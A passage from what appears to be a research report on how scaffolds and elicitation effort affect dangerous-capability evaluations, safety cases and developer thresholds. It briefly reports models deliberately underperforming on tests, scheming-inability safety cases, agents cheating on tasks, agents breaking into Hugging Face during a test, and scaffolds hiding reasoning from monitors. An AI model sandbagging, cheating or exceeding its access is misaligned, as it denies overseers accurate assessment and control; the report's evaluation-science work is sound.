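The first premise is a measurement, but it can mislead. A model that refuses a dangerous request gets a low score even if it could have carried the request out, and a model may underperform deliberately. The test tasks may also represent the danger poorly. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) raises this last objection to Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the situational awareness and stealth it would need to scheme against its developers. The argument inferred the absence of an internal capability from behaviour on specific tasks. The reviewers conclude that behavioural tests of a model whose workings are unknown cannot by themselves justify a high-stakes deployment.

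The second premise is the hardest to support, because it is about scaffolds that may not exist yet. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the unresolved objections to a safety case that builds on DeepMind's. One, rated high in severity, is that scaffolding, tools, memory and accumulated context might give the model a stealth capability that it lacked in the test.

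Developers often rely on a comparison instead. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of leading AI developers, describes clearing a new model because it scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model that the developer already considers safe. If a better scaffold added the same number of logits to both models, the new one would still score lower, and the developer would not need to estimate Δ. But scaffolds don't help all models equally, as the 24-task shift between Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra showed, so the new model could score higher than the older one with a new scaffold. The comparison is stronger if people have used the older model for a long time without serious harm, because they will have tried many scaffolds that its developer never tested.

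The Forum also describes tests of the skills an attacker would need to cause serious harm, and simulations of large parts of an attack. A low result on either shows that a model lacks a capability only if the second premise holds, so the Forum lists proper elicitation among the conditions for valid findings.

### METR's support for the second premise

For example, METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, to assess whether OpenAI's systems could, within six months, speed up AI research more than tenfold or keep themselves running without human help. The model's measured time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

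METR then looked for ways this could be a serious underestimate. It tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction, and both seemed to do worse than its own. With Codex, the estimated horizon was under an hour. METR could not run these scaffolds on exactly the same tasks, and it had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold. It also allowed up to 32 million tokens per attempt and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Removing seven faulty tasks raised the horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes, and counting attempts in which the model cheated as successes gave 3 hours 50 minutes.

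An outside tester can't try techniques it doesn't know about, so METR also asked OpenAI, which stated that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR did not verify this independently. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve the report before publication.

Finally, METR extrapolated the past growth in time horizons. Its pessimistic estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and it judged that most reasonable projections would stay below 20 hours, which it considered too short for a model to pose either danger. The projection covers new models as well as better scaffolds, but it assumes that the trend continues. METR warns that an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

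These checks make a large underestimate less likely, but they don't set a firm upper limit. Two of the scaffolds METR tried were worse than its own, which is weak evidence about the best scaffold somebody might build.

### Evidence on the elicitation gap

For *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, on SWE-bench Verified. Their simple scaffold gave the model a shell, a Python interpreter and a file editor, and deleted the oldest messages when the context window was full. Each run could use up to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. The agent solved around 33% of the tasks, while the best public scaffold known to use the same model solved 62.2%.

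The two scaffolds differed in many ways. Pimpale and colleagues explain that the best scaffolds typically give the model more tools or computing time, and often build in knowledge of the benchmark, for example by using separate prompts for finding a fault and writing a test for it. The gap therefore shows how far a quick test can fall short of what competing developers achieve on a popular benchmark, but not how much any one improvement contributed.

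The more recent *HarnessOpt-Bench* (2026) kept the model, tasks and number of runs fixed and changed only the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench tasks, the starting scaffold scored 24%, while five ready-made coding scaffolds scored between 33% and 61%. The gap between 24% and 61% is about 1.6 logits, compared with 1.2 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The starting scaffold was intended for other programs to improve, so a careful evaluator would probably have started with a better one.

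In 2023, Davidson and colleagues tried to compare many kinds of improvement on one scale, which they called the compute-equivalent gain. It is an estimate of how many times as much training compute a model without a given technique would need to reach the same score. Most of the techniques they surveyed had a gain of more than five, and some more than 20. One agent scaffold had a gain of over ten on a set of short programming problems, but it made each answer about 80 times as expensive to produce. When a technique required further training, that training typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

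These figures are rough. Davidson and colleagues took them from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen benchmarks that favoured their own techniques. The ratio can also be high because extra training does little for a particular test. Davidson and colleagues warn that the ratio means little for many agent scaffolds, because no model could browse the web or run code without a scaffold. The survey covers much older models, so it is now mainly useful as evidence that large gains can require few resources.

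Evaluators usually have limited time to look for such gains. According to Starace, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models in its original time-horizon paper and did less for the others. That is a serious effort for one evaluation, but very little compared with the work that goes into a commercial coding product. METR treats the horizons measured with these scaffolds as reasonable lower bounds.

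*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measures the capability gap between the models that academic papers tested and the best model available at the time. It is sometimes cited as evidence on the elicitation gap, which is a different quantity. Starace cites a version that covered 4,766 papers and found a median gap of 10.85 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The September 2026 version identifies 18,574 papers and gives a median gap of 10.45 points for the 12,668 in its main analysis. That gap is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

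The gap in this audit is between different models, so it does not show how much any one model's score would rise with better elicitation. The gap also depends on estimated test dates, and its median was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests. The audit's findings on disclosure are more relevant to the inability argument. Only 21.2% of the full papers on reasoning models reported whether the models' private reasoning was on or off. Without such details, readers of a negative result cannot judge how much the score might have risen with better elicitation.

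Large gaps mostly appear when one of the scaffolds is crude or poorly suited to the task, so an evaluator who already uses a good scaffold may have less to gain from a better one. But the gap may not disappear as models improve. Starace predicted that stronger models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, and that prediction failed.

### Adding a margin to a measured score

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rise from 33% to 62.2% can serve as an example of a margin:

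$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.622}{0.378} - \ln\frac{0.33}{0.67} \approx 1.2.$$

Suppose a developer's threshold is a 50% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks. If better elicitation added 1.2 logits, a measured score of 30% would rise to 59%, which is over the threshold. A score of 20% would rise to 45% and stay below it. To stay below the threshold with this margin, a model would have to score under about 23%.

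The table applies the same calculation to three margins. The smallest comes from Pimpale and colleagues, who forecast that success rates on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, would be 55% with weak elicitation and 66% with strong elicitation in January 2026.

| Measured score | With 0.5 logits (Cybench forecasts) | With 1.2 logits (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | With 1.6 logits (*HarnessOpt-Bench*) |
|---|---|---|---|
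| 10% | 15% | 27% | 35% |
| 20% | 29% | 45% | 55% |
| 30% | 41% | 59% | 68% |

A measured score of 20% passes with the first two margins and fails with the third. Noise can also change the result. If the 20% comes from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, the upper end of its 95% interval is about 28%, and adding 1.2 logits raises that to more than 55%. A cautious developer would add the margin to the upper end of the interval.

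Evaluators cannot assume that the 1.2-logit gap from code repair applies to other tasks. Pimpale and colleagues think the gap on Cybench was smaller because people had put far less effort into that benchmark. A small gap may therefore mean either that elicitation can add little or that nobody has tried very hard. Many dangerous tasks have probably also received little effort, because they have no public leaderboard on which developers compete.

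The margin also depends on the type of task. A developer can test a code repair in minutes and use the result to improve the scaffold. Someone trying to make a biological weapon cannot check each attempt as easily, so the same effort may add less. But a long task leaves more room for gains from better memory than a single code repair does. The scaffold the tester starts with matters too, because adding 1.2 logits to a score from a well-developed scaffold might count the same improvements twice.

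METR's result for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how a margin works with time horizons. The model's 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, which implies that its log-odds of success fell by about 0.57 each time a task doubled in length. At that slope, a scaffold worth 1.2 logits would multiply the 50% horizon by about 4.3, from 2 hours 42 minutes to between 11 and 12 hours. This is still below 20 hours, so METR's conclusion about the model it tested could hold even with a gap as large as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The forecast has less room, because going from 13 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours would take only about 0.3 logits. However, the forecast is already pessimistic, and the past trend includes some progress in scaffolds.

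### Automatic scaffold improvement

People used to improve scaffolds by reading records of failed runs and editing the prompts, tools and code. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, gave this work to agents. Their system begins with a scaffold that has only a shell and repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts every task in the benchmark, more than once.
2. A second agent reads the records and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
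3. A third agent edits the scaffold's files and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break.
4. After the next round of attempts, the system compares the predictions with the results and undoes edits that did not work.

All the agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose weights did not change. The editing agent could not alter the scorer, switch models or raise the reasoning budget. Over ten rounds, which took about 32 hours, the success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%. OpenAI's Codex scaffold scored 71.9%.

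The gain is about 0.37 logits, but some of it may be luck or overfitting. Lin and colleagues report the best version from the ten rounds. With two attempts per task, the highest-scoring of ten equally good scaffolds would score roughly 4 points above their average by chance. The system also searched for improvements on the same 89 tasks used for the final score. On SWE-bench Verified, which it had not used in the search, the new scaffold scored 75.6% and the original 75.2%, a difference of two tasks in 500.

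There is better evidence that the changes help other models. On the same Terminal-Bench tasks, the new scaffold raised the scores of three models from other developers by 5.1 to 10.1 percentage points. So improving a scaffold with one model can make an earlier negative result for a different model out of date. However, this test doesn't rule out overfitting to the tasks, because the tasks were the same.

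Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, checked directly for overfitting. They used 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1 to improve the scaffold, ten more to choose the best version and the other 34 to test it. The average success rate of three models on the test tasks was 63.2% both before and after the scaffold was changed. They ran Lin and colleagues' system without its search of public sources for ideas, so the full system might do somewhat better.

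They also compared scaffold improvement with trying again. When the agents could see the benchmark's test results, the average success rate for a single attempt in the original scaffold was 67.6%. Five independent attempts solved 82.0% of the tasks, and five attempts that each built on the last solved 87.1%. Five attempts that were used to improve the scaffold along the way solved 79.0%. Without the test results, choosing among five attempts raised the score only from 68.2% to 72.3%.

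These results are less reassuring for a safety evaluator than they first appear. The rise from 67.6% to 87.1% is about 1.2 logits, as large as the gap for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it needed only retries and a reliable way to check whether an attempt succeeded. An attacker who can see whether a break-in worked can check this. Poor generalisation also matters less to an attacker with a single target, because the scaffold only has to work on that target.

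Wang and colleagues found large gains when the scaffold adapted to one task at a time. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, the agent could rewrite its memory, skills and tools while it played. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 77.5%, compared with 43.3% with a fixed scaffold and the same limit of 2,000 actions. GPT-5.6 Terra, an OpenAI model, rose from 21.1% to 38.2%. When the agents could rewrite only their memory, they scored 59.3% and 25.9%, so the new skills and tools accounted for much of the gain. Wang and colleagues think the method worked on these games and not on Terminal-Bench because the games give frequent feedback and leave plenty of room for improvement.

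Other automatic systems report high scores on Terminal-Bench. *Meta-Harness* (2026) reached 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for a leading hand-built scaffold. That 1.7-point lead on 89 tasks could easily be chance, so the result is better evidence that automatic search can match skilled engineers than that it can beat them. *MemoHarness* (2026) reports 80.6%, 8.4 points above Codex, but cautions that its comparisons with commercial products don't isolate the scaffold's effect.

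Matching them is enough to make a negative result go out of date sooner. Few people will spend weeks of skilled work tuning a scaffold for a particular dangerous task, but many more can do it if it takes a day and a half of computing. The model that rewrites the scaffold can also be newer than the model that runs in it, so progress in new models could raise the highest score that old ones can reach. *Evo-Bench* (2026) already tests how well different models improve a shared scaffold for a fixed model.

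If better elicitation adds *r* logits a month, a negative result lasts for about

$$\frac{1}{r}\left(\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - \ln\frac{s}{1-s}\right)$$

months. A measured 20% is 1.39 logits below a threshold of 50%. It would last about 14 months if *r* were 0.1 and about seven months if *r* were 0.2. These rates are only illustrations. The true rate is hard to estimate for dangerous tasks, and it may come in jumps when someone releases a much better scaffold.

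### Margins, stronger testers and retesting

Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means starting safeguards at a capability level below the dangerous one. The developer could, for example, lower the success rate at which it counts a task as passed. A buffer is easy to apply, but with a margin of 1.6 logits and a threshold of 50%, any model that scores above 17% would need safeguards, including many that might never become dangerous. A margin that is too small would give the developer false confidence. The developer should therefore estimate the margin from the best scaffold the testers have used, on tasks as close as possible to the dangerous ones.

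Another approach is to give testers advantages that the actor in question would not have, such as a much larger token budget, expert hints, unreleased tools or a version of the model that does not refuse. If the agent still fails, the actor is less likely to succeed with fewer resources. This argument is most convincing when the actor is a beginner or a small group. It is less convincing for a large community of users, who together can try far more scaffolds over a year than a few testers can in several weeks.

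Testers can also use automatic scaffold improvement themselves. Searching for a scaffold and scoring it on the same tasks inflates the score, which is a flaw when the aim is to show that the scaffold is generally better. For a claim that the model lacks a capability, an inflated score errs on the side of caution. If the model still scores well below the threshold with a scaffold tuned to the test tasks, that is stronger evidence of inability than the same result with a general scaffold.

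Before the evaluation, a developer can go beyond what scaffolds can do by training a copy of the model on correct solutions to tasks similar to the dangerous ones. Davidson and colleagues' cost estimates suggest that this is affordable for a company that has already paid for the original training. If the trained copy still fails, the cause is unlikely to be a missing prompt or an unfamiliar tool format. But the extra training can be poor, and training on short exercises may not make up for a scaffold that loses information during a long task. The training also gives the developer less of an advantage over attackers if the weights are published, because attackers can then train the model too.

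Even with these measures, a result can go out of date, so the developer also needs a rule for when to retest. A fixed date is simple, but it can miss a sudden improvement. The developer could add triggers, such as a new scaffold that substantially raises the same model's score on a harmless benchmark of related skills. With a margin of 1.2 logits, the developer might retest after a gain of 0.6, such as a rise from 50% to about 65%. Other reasonable triggers are new tools, a much larger budget for users, or a change in how the product stores memory. The trigger should come well before the margin is used up, because retesting and adding safeguards take time.

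Retesting after release helps only if the developer can act on the result. A developer that hosts its model can restrict access or add safeguards when a new scaffold takes the model past the threshold, but one that has published the weights cannot recall them. People may keep improving scaffolds for that model for years, so the margin has to cover the whole period in which people might use it. No one can estimate the gain from scaffolds that far ahead with much confidence.

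A developer can also make its safety case rely less on the model's inability. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* notes that many of the objections it lists would defeat an argument based on inability alone. They matter less to its own safety case, which relies mainly on controls and other safeguards. The paper says there are strong reasons to drop the inability argument altogether. The developer would then have to show that the safeguards work even if the model is run in a better scaffold than the one tested.

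## Developers' capability thresholds and when their results can be compared

AI developers rely on low scores most heavily in their safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published such a framework. A capability threshold can describe what a model can do, what a deployed system can do with its tools and permissions, or how much help a person gets from using it. A new scaffold can change what the system can do and how much it helps people, even when the model stays the same.

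### How the frameworks deal with scaffolds

Two of the four thresholds in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concern chemical and biological weapons. An AI system reaches the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. It reaches the second if a well-funded team could use it for work that would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Both thresholds are defined by the help a system gives its users, who may supply their own scaffold.

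Another threshold concerns misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Whether a system reaches it depends on how much people rely on the system, what it has access to, and how capable it is of autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could therefore be below the threshold in a chat window and above it in a scaffold that lets it edit the code for training the next model.

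Anthropic has dropped its original numerical rules on elicitation, which included spending 1% of compute on elicitation and keeping a sixfold buffer. In October 2024 it replaced them with a general requirement to match the effort expected of adversaries, saying that the science of evaluations was not mature enough to support a precise buffer. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, and version 3.4 has no rule on scaffolds or elicitation. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk and to publish its evidence, so readers have to judge the elicitation from each report.

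The 2024 version also required a new assessment after six months of accumulated "post-training enhancements", a term that Davidson and colleagues use for scaffolds and other things. Version 3.4 does not require this. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It adds a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks. If someone released a much better scaffold for an existing model, Anthropic could wait for the next regular report to assess it. If better elicitation added 0.2 logits a month, it would add 1.2 logits in six months, as much as the gap between the simple and best scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

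Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, 2026) defines "critical capability levels" for models or systems. Its levels for weapons and cyberattacks describe the help a model or system gives an actor, compared with a world without generative AI. In its evaluations, Google DeepMind seeks to apply "appropriate scaffolding, inference compute, and other augmentations" to assess the systems that people will probably build with the model. This target is close to the best score a given actor could reach, but the framework does not specify a minimum budget or how to decide which scaffold is appropriate.

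Google DeepMind assesses each new frontier model before its first external deployment. It reassesses later versions only if their performance has risen materially and the rise could undermine the case for accepting the risk. It screens for such changes after a post-training run, using the model's origin, size, modality and benchmark scores. Adding a new scaffold to the same weights doesn't require a post-training run, so this screening could miss it.

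Other parts of the framework give some protection. Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds", which should give warning if a model might reach a critical level before the next assessment. It can test more often if progress outpaces this safety buffer, and it monitors models after release. However, if a model reaches an alert threshold, the company can change that threshold if it judges that the model is still far from the critical level. That judgement again depends on elicitation. A model that stays below every level counts as an acceptable risk because "it should not possess the capabilities required", so an error in elicitation could lead directly to a wrong release decision.

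OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is more explicit. It asks evaluators to approximate what the adversary in each threat model could get from the model, using the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that rarely refuses, and it treats the result as a lower bound. A new agent or a significant new feature for an existing model can also require a new assessment, even if the weights are unchanged.

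*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising this framework after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version by December, but it has changed some of its practices. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use, and again before it moves to customers. Each review considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and access. These reviews can catch some scaffold effects, because access depends partly on the scaffold.

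The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories promise to match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve, and to test with scaffolds and tools like those they expect people to use. They also promise to update their reports to regulators when there are reasonable grounds to think the case for accepting a model's risks no longer holds, which can include new tools or integrations. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all signed the code, so it may fill gaps in their own policies. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices align with the code and a California law, but says its *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation.

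### A score, an outcome and a rate

None of the three companies defines its main thresholds as a benchmark score, and the results for GPT-6 Astra show why doing so would be difficult. Astra would have been below a threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and above it with the Provider Adapter harness. Using the same scaffold for every test would make the threshold consistent, but the test would become less relevant as attackers adopted better scaffolds. In 2024 Anthropic stopped using prespecified evaluations for its thresholds, partly because such tests can miss emerging risks.

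Most of the companies' thresholds describe an outcome, such as helping someone make a weapon, and don't mention scaffolds, so their definitions don't need revision when scaffolds improve. The evidence about whether a model has reached a threshold does need updating, because tests of how much a model helps people can use only the scaffolds that exist at the time.

An outcome threshold also needs a fixed baseline. Suppose that 5% of amateurs could complete a dangerous task without AI, and that four successive models raised this to 10%, 15%, 20% and 25%. Each model adds only five points over the previous one, but the last adds 20 points over the rate without AI. If developers compared each model only with its predecessor, no single release might seem dangerous. Google DeepMind avoids this problem by using a world without generative AI as its baseline. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example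 of a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, and these include rates.

| Developer | Threshold based on a rate of progress | Threshold based on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI | AI could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
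| Google DeepMind | Progress substantially faster than historical rates after using AI | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
| OpenAI, Critical level | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | A research agent better than human scientists |

Doubling the rate of progress would probably take more than doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic gives the example of a year in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the rate, one year would bring two years of progress, an 81-fold gain. If compute still grew threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal algorithmic progress.

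A rate depends on scaffolds in a different way from a single score. Suppose an index of capability is the sum of a contribution *m* from models and a contribution *s* from scaffolds. Between two dates, its rate of growth is

$$\frac{\Delta I}{\Delta t} = \frac{\Delta m}{\Delta t} + \frac{\Delta s}{\Delta t}.$$

If evaluators use the same scaffold throughout, even a poor one, *s* is constant and cancels out of the rate. If they switch to a better scaffold partway through, progress seems to accelerate. Suppose the index used to grow by 10 points a year. If models then add 15 points in a year and a new scaffold adds 4, the measured rate is 1.9 times the old one, although models improved at only 1.5 times the old rate.

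Whether to count the 4 points depends on the purpose of the threshold. AI may have written the new scaffold, which would make it a product of automated research. But a single switch to a better scaffold cannot recur every year, and Anthropic intends its threshold to capture self-reinforcing acceleration.

### Anthropic's decision on its research threshold

In November 2026 METR published an 11-week investigation of AI research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark index for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives a wider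 interval of about 1.3 to 3 for METR's overall estimate of the speed-up. Both intervals include values below 2, so these figures alone don't establish that the pace of progress has doubled.

Employees with access to Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR collected these estimates through informal polls and interviews, so they are much weaker evidence than the index. A 12-fold productivity gain is still compatible with roughly doubled progress if computing power or other parts of the research did not speed up as much.

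Five days after METR's report, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its stock-market prospectus that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that it relied on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The day before the announcement, Anthropic had concluded in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true because the system card's conclusion is about a single model and the prospectus statement is about the company's research.

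The difference may affect whether Anthropic must obtain an outside review. It must do so when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and withholds information that readers need to judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic defines a highly capable model as one that crosses the research threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its existing models has, the November decision may not trigger a review by itself.

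Anthropic had also changed the threshold's wording in April and July. Under the July wording, steady or slowing progress does not count, even if progress would be much slower without AI. For example, suppose AI doubles the speed of research while other obstacles halve it. Progress continues at the old rate, so Anthropic has not reached its threshold, although AI contributes as much as it does in a company whose progress doubles.

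### One model against a fixed threshold

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August 2026 that the company could not rule out that its model Astra was at the Critical level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI based this on several days of internal evaluations and on expert assessments. After further tests, it concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the level, the first of its models to do so. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, "with the right tools and access" Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

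The two announcements depend on scaffolds in different ways. For the August announcement, OpenAI only had to be unsure whether better tests would show the capability. For the September one, it needed evidence of success, which later scaffolds cannot overturn.

The September finding does not establish who could reproduce it. Many attackers could assemble "the right tools" if these are a command line and standard security software, but far fewer could if they are an unusual internal scaffold with a very large budget. OpenAI's definition of the Critical level includes tools, so the capability belongs to the model working with those tools. To apply the result to a particular product or attacker, readers would need to know the scaffold, the number of attempts and the cost of each success.

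Developers need more evidence of this kind to show that a model is below a threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims in its argument about misaligned AI. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and Anthropic lists the possibility that these capabilities are stronger than it believes as a limitation. The other claims concern the models' alignment and the safeguards around them, so the argument doesn't depend entirely on the models lacking these capabilities.

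### Successive models and bridge runs

A developer that tests each new model in its latest scaffold cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. To help separate the two, the evaluator can do a bridge run, retesting the old model in the new scaffold on the same tasks and with the same limits. If possible, it also tests the new model in the old scaffold.

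Suppose the four combinations give these success rates:

| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 52% |
| New model | 55% | 60% |

Without a bridge run, the developer sees only the rise from 40% to 60%. Changing the scaffold first adds 12 points, and changing the model then adds 8. Changing the model first adds 15 points, and changing the scaffold then adds 5. The model therefore accounts for 8 or 15 of the 20 points, depending on the order.

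The shares differ because the new model and new scaffold add less together than their separate gains would suggest:

$$60 - 55 - 52 + 40 = -7.$$

The new model and the new scaffold may prevent the same failures. For example, the old model may often have formatted requests badly. If the new model formats them correctly and the new scaffold repairs bad ones, either change makes the other less useful. The choice of scale doesn't explain this, because the model also accounts for 40% or 75% of the gain when it is measured in logits.

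We could average the two orders and credit the model with 11.5 points, but this is a convention, not a measure of the model's true share. Choosing the figure that fits the question is better. The new model adds 8 points for someone who has already adopted the new scaffold and 15 for someone who keeps the old one.

A bridge run can also overturn an earlier safety decision. With a threshold of 50%, the developer would have cleared the old model when it scored 40%. It scores 52% with the new scaffold, so the developer has to reconsider a model that may already have many users. A developer that uses the bridge run only to measure its latest model could easily miss this.

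The evaluator needs many attempts to measure small differences. With one attempt at each of 200 tasks, the new model's 8-point gain in the new scaffold has a 95% interval of roughly −2 to 18 points, assuming the two sets of results are independent. With 800 attempts per combination of model and scaffold, the interval narrows to about 3 to 13 points. Comparing the results task by task would usually narrow it further. The developer also has to keep old models available for testing after retiring them.

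METR effectively did bridge runs when it tested five models in both Vivaria and Inspect. ARC Prize's results for two OpenAI models cover only three of the four combinations of model and harness. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the adapter at the same effort setting. If we change the model first, the model accounts for 54.9 percentage points of the total rise and the harness for 35.9. To calculate the shares in the other order, ARC Prize would need to test Sol with the adapter on the same games.

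### Models of different developers

Comparisons between developers can affect how strictly a company applies its own framework. When deciding whether to release a model, Google DeepMind may consider whether a similarly capable model with weaker safeguards is already public. Some of Anthropic's promises to delay development apply only when it has a significant lead or when all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often not know enough to tell whether these conditions are met.

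An unfair comparison between models can weaken safeguards. Suppose a developer tests its own model in a basic scaffold and compares the result with a rival's published score from a well-tuned scaffold. The rival's model may seem equally dangerous when it is actually less capable, and the developer could then conclude that its own release adds little risk. The developer should test both models in both scaffolds if it can, and otherwise not rely on the comparison.

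Threshold names are not comparable across developers either. A company whose progress AI had accelerated threefold would meet Anthropic's rate threshold but not OpenAI's Critical threshold, which requires a fivefold acceleration. Two developers' models may therefore be equally capable even if only one developer announces that its model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds that would use a measure of the model without a scaffold. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, recommends perplexity alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability *p_i* to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next, its perplexity is

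$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

Lower perplexity is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Calculating perplexity requires no tools, memory or control loop, so a better scaffold cannot change the result.

Comparing perplexity across developers still requires common rules. Suppose two models assign a passage the same total log probability, −160 (natural log), but one splits it into 100 tokens and the other into 80. Their perplexities are about 5.0 and 7.4, although they predict the passage equally well. Evaluators can avoid this by dividing the log probability by the number of characters instead of tokens. They also need text that neither model has seen in training, and must decide whether to test the models before or after later training stages, which can change how well they predict ordinary text.

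Perplexity's main drawback is that it cannot detect risk from a new scaffold. If better memory allowed an existing model to carry out a long cyberattack, its perplexity would stay the same. A perplexity threshold could help evaluators decide which models to examine closely, but they would still have to test agents. OpenAI says the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. Monitorability can also depend on the scaffold, since a scaffold that discards the reasoning or hides it from the monitor leaves less to check.

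### The Harness Card

One proposal for making scores easier to compare is to report each agent's score with a Harness Card, a standard form that describes the scaffold. To be useful for decisions about thresholds, the card would need at least the following entries.

| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Scaffold version | Token use more than doubled between two neighbouring versions of Qwen Code |
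| Memory and private reasoning | Astra scored 62.7% or 98.6% at the same effort setting |
| Tools and network access | With web access, some models downloaded the published repair |
| Limits on turns, tokens and time | A ten-step limit left some agents too few steps to read the file |
| Memory and processor limits | Removing them raised a Terminal-Bench score by 6 points |
| Attempts and counting rule | One agent's results ranged from 15.5% to 52.9% under different rules |
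| Other scaffolds tried | A low score is stronger evidence after serious attempts to raise it |

The last entry matters most for a safety claim and is the hardest to standardise. "We tried three scaffolds" could mean three weeks of work on each or an afternoon with three ready-made products. The card should therefore also state the hours and computing budget spent on elicitation, and whether the testers tuned the scaffold on the test tasks.

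Some developers will object that their scaffolds are trade secrets, and a detailed card for a cyber test could also help attackers. Under its rules for Risk Reports, Anthropic may withhold proprietary or dangerous details from the public version, but it must disclose that it has done so. In a full external review, outside reviewers receive every section with almost nothing removed. A developer could likewise publish a short card and give the complete one to a reviewer, who would check that the short version isn't misleading. This works only if the reviewer is independent and free to publish disagreements.

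Cost is a weaker objection to the card itself, because the scaffold's software could record most of the entries automatically, which would also help with scaffolds that change several times a week. The runs needed to compare scaffolds are much more expensive. ARC Prize's reported runs with Astra cost about $17,000 to $48,000 each, so testing two models in two such harnesses could cost more than $100,000. A developer could save money by using a small set of tasks for routine bridge runs and keeping the full test for results near a threshold.

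### When a threshold keeps its meaning

A threshold first needs to specify what it applies to. Anthropic's policy covers both models and the pace of research, so the company could report within two days that Mythos 5.2 had not met its research threshold and that the company itself had. A framework should state which safeguards apply when a model crosses the threshold and which apply when only the company's rate of progress does.

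The evidence needed also depends on the claim. One valid success was enough for OpenAI to find that Astra had reached the Critical level. Concluding that a model is below a threshold requires tests with scaffolds at least as good and budgets at least as large as the relevant attacker's, plus a margin for later improvement. If the threshold is a rate of progress, evaluators need to hold the scaffold constant or measure the effect of changing it. Otherwise, a one-time improvement in the scaffold could look like faster progress in models.

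Developers have to retest when the system as a whole changes, including its scaffold. In the bridge-run example, the old model's score rose from 40% to 52% with the same weights, while Google DeepMind screens models after post-training. A developer that screens mainly when weights change should also screen after major scaffold improvements, including those released by others.

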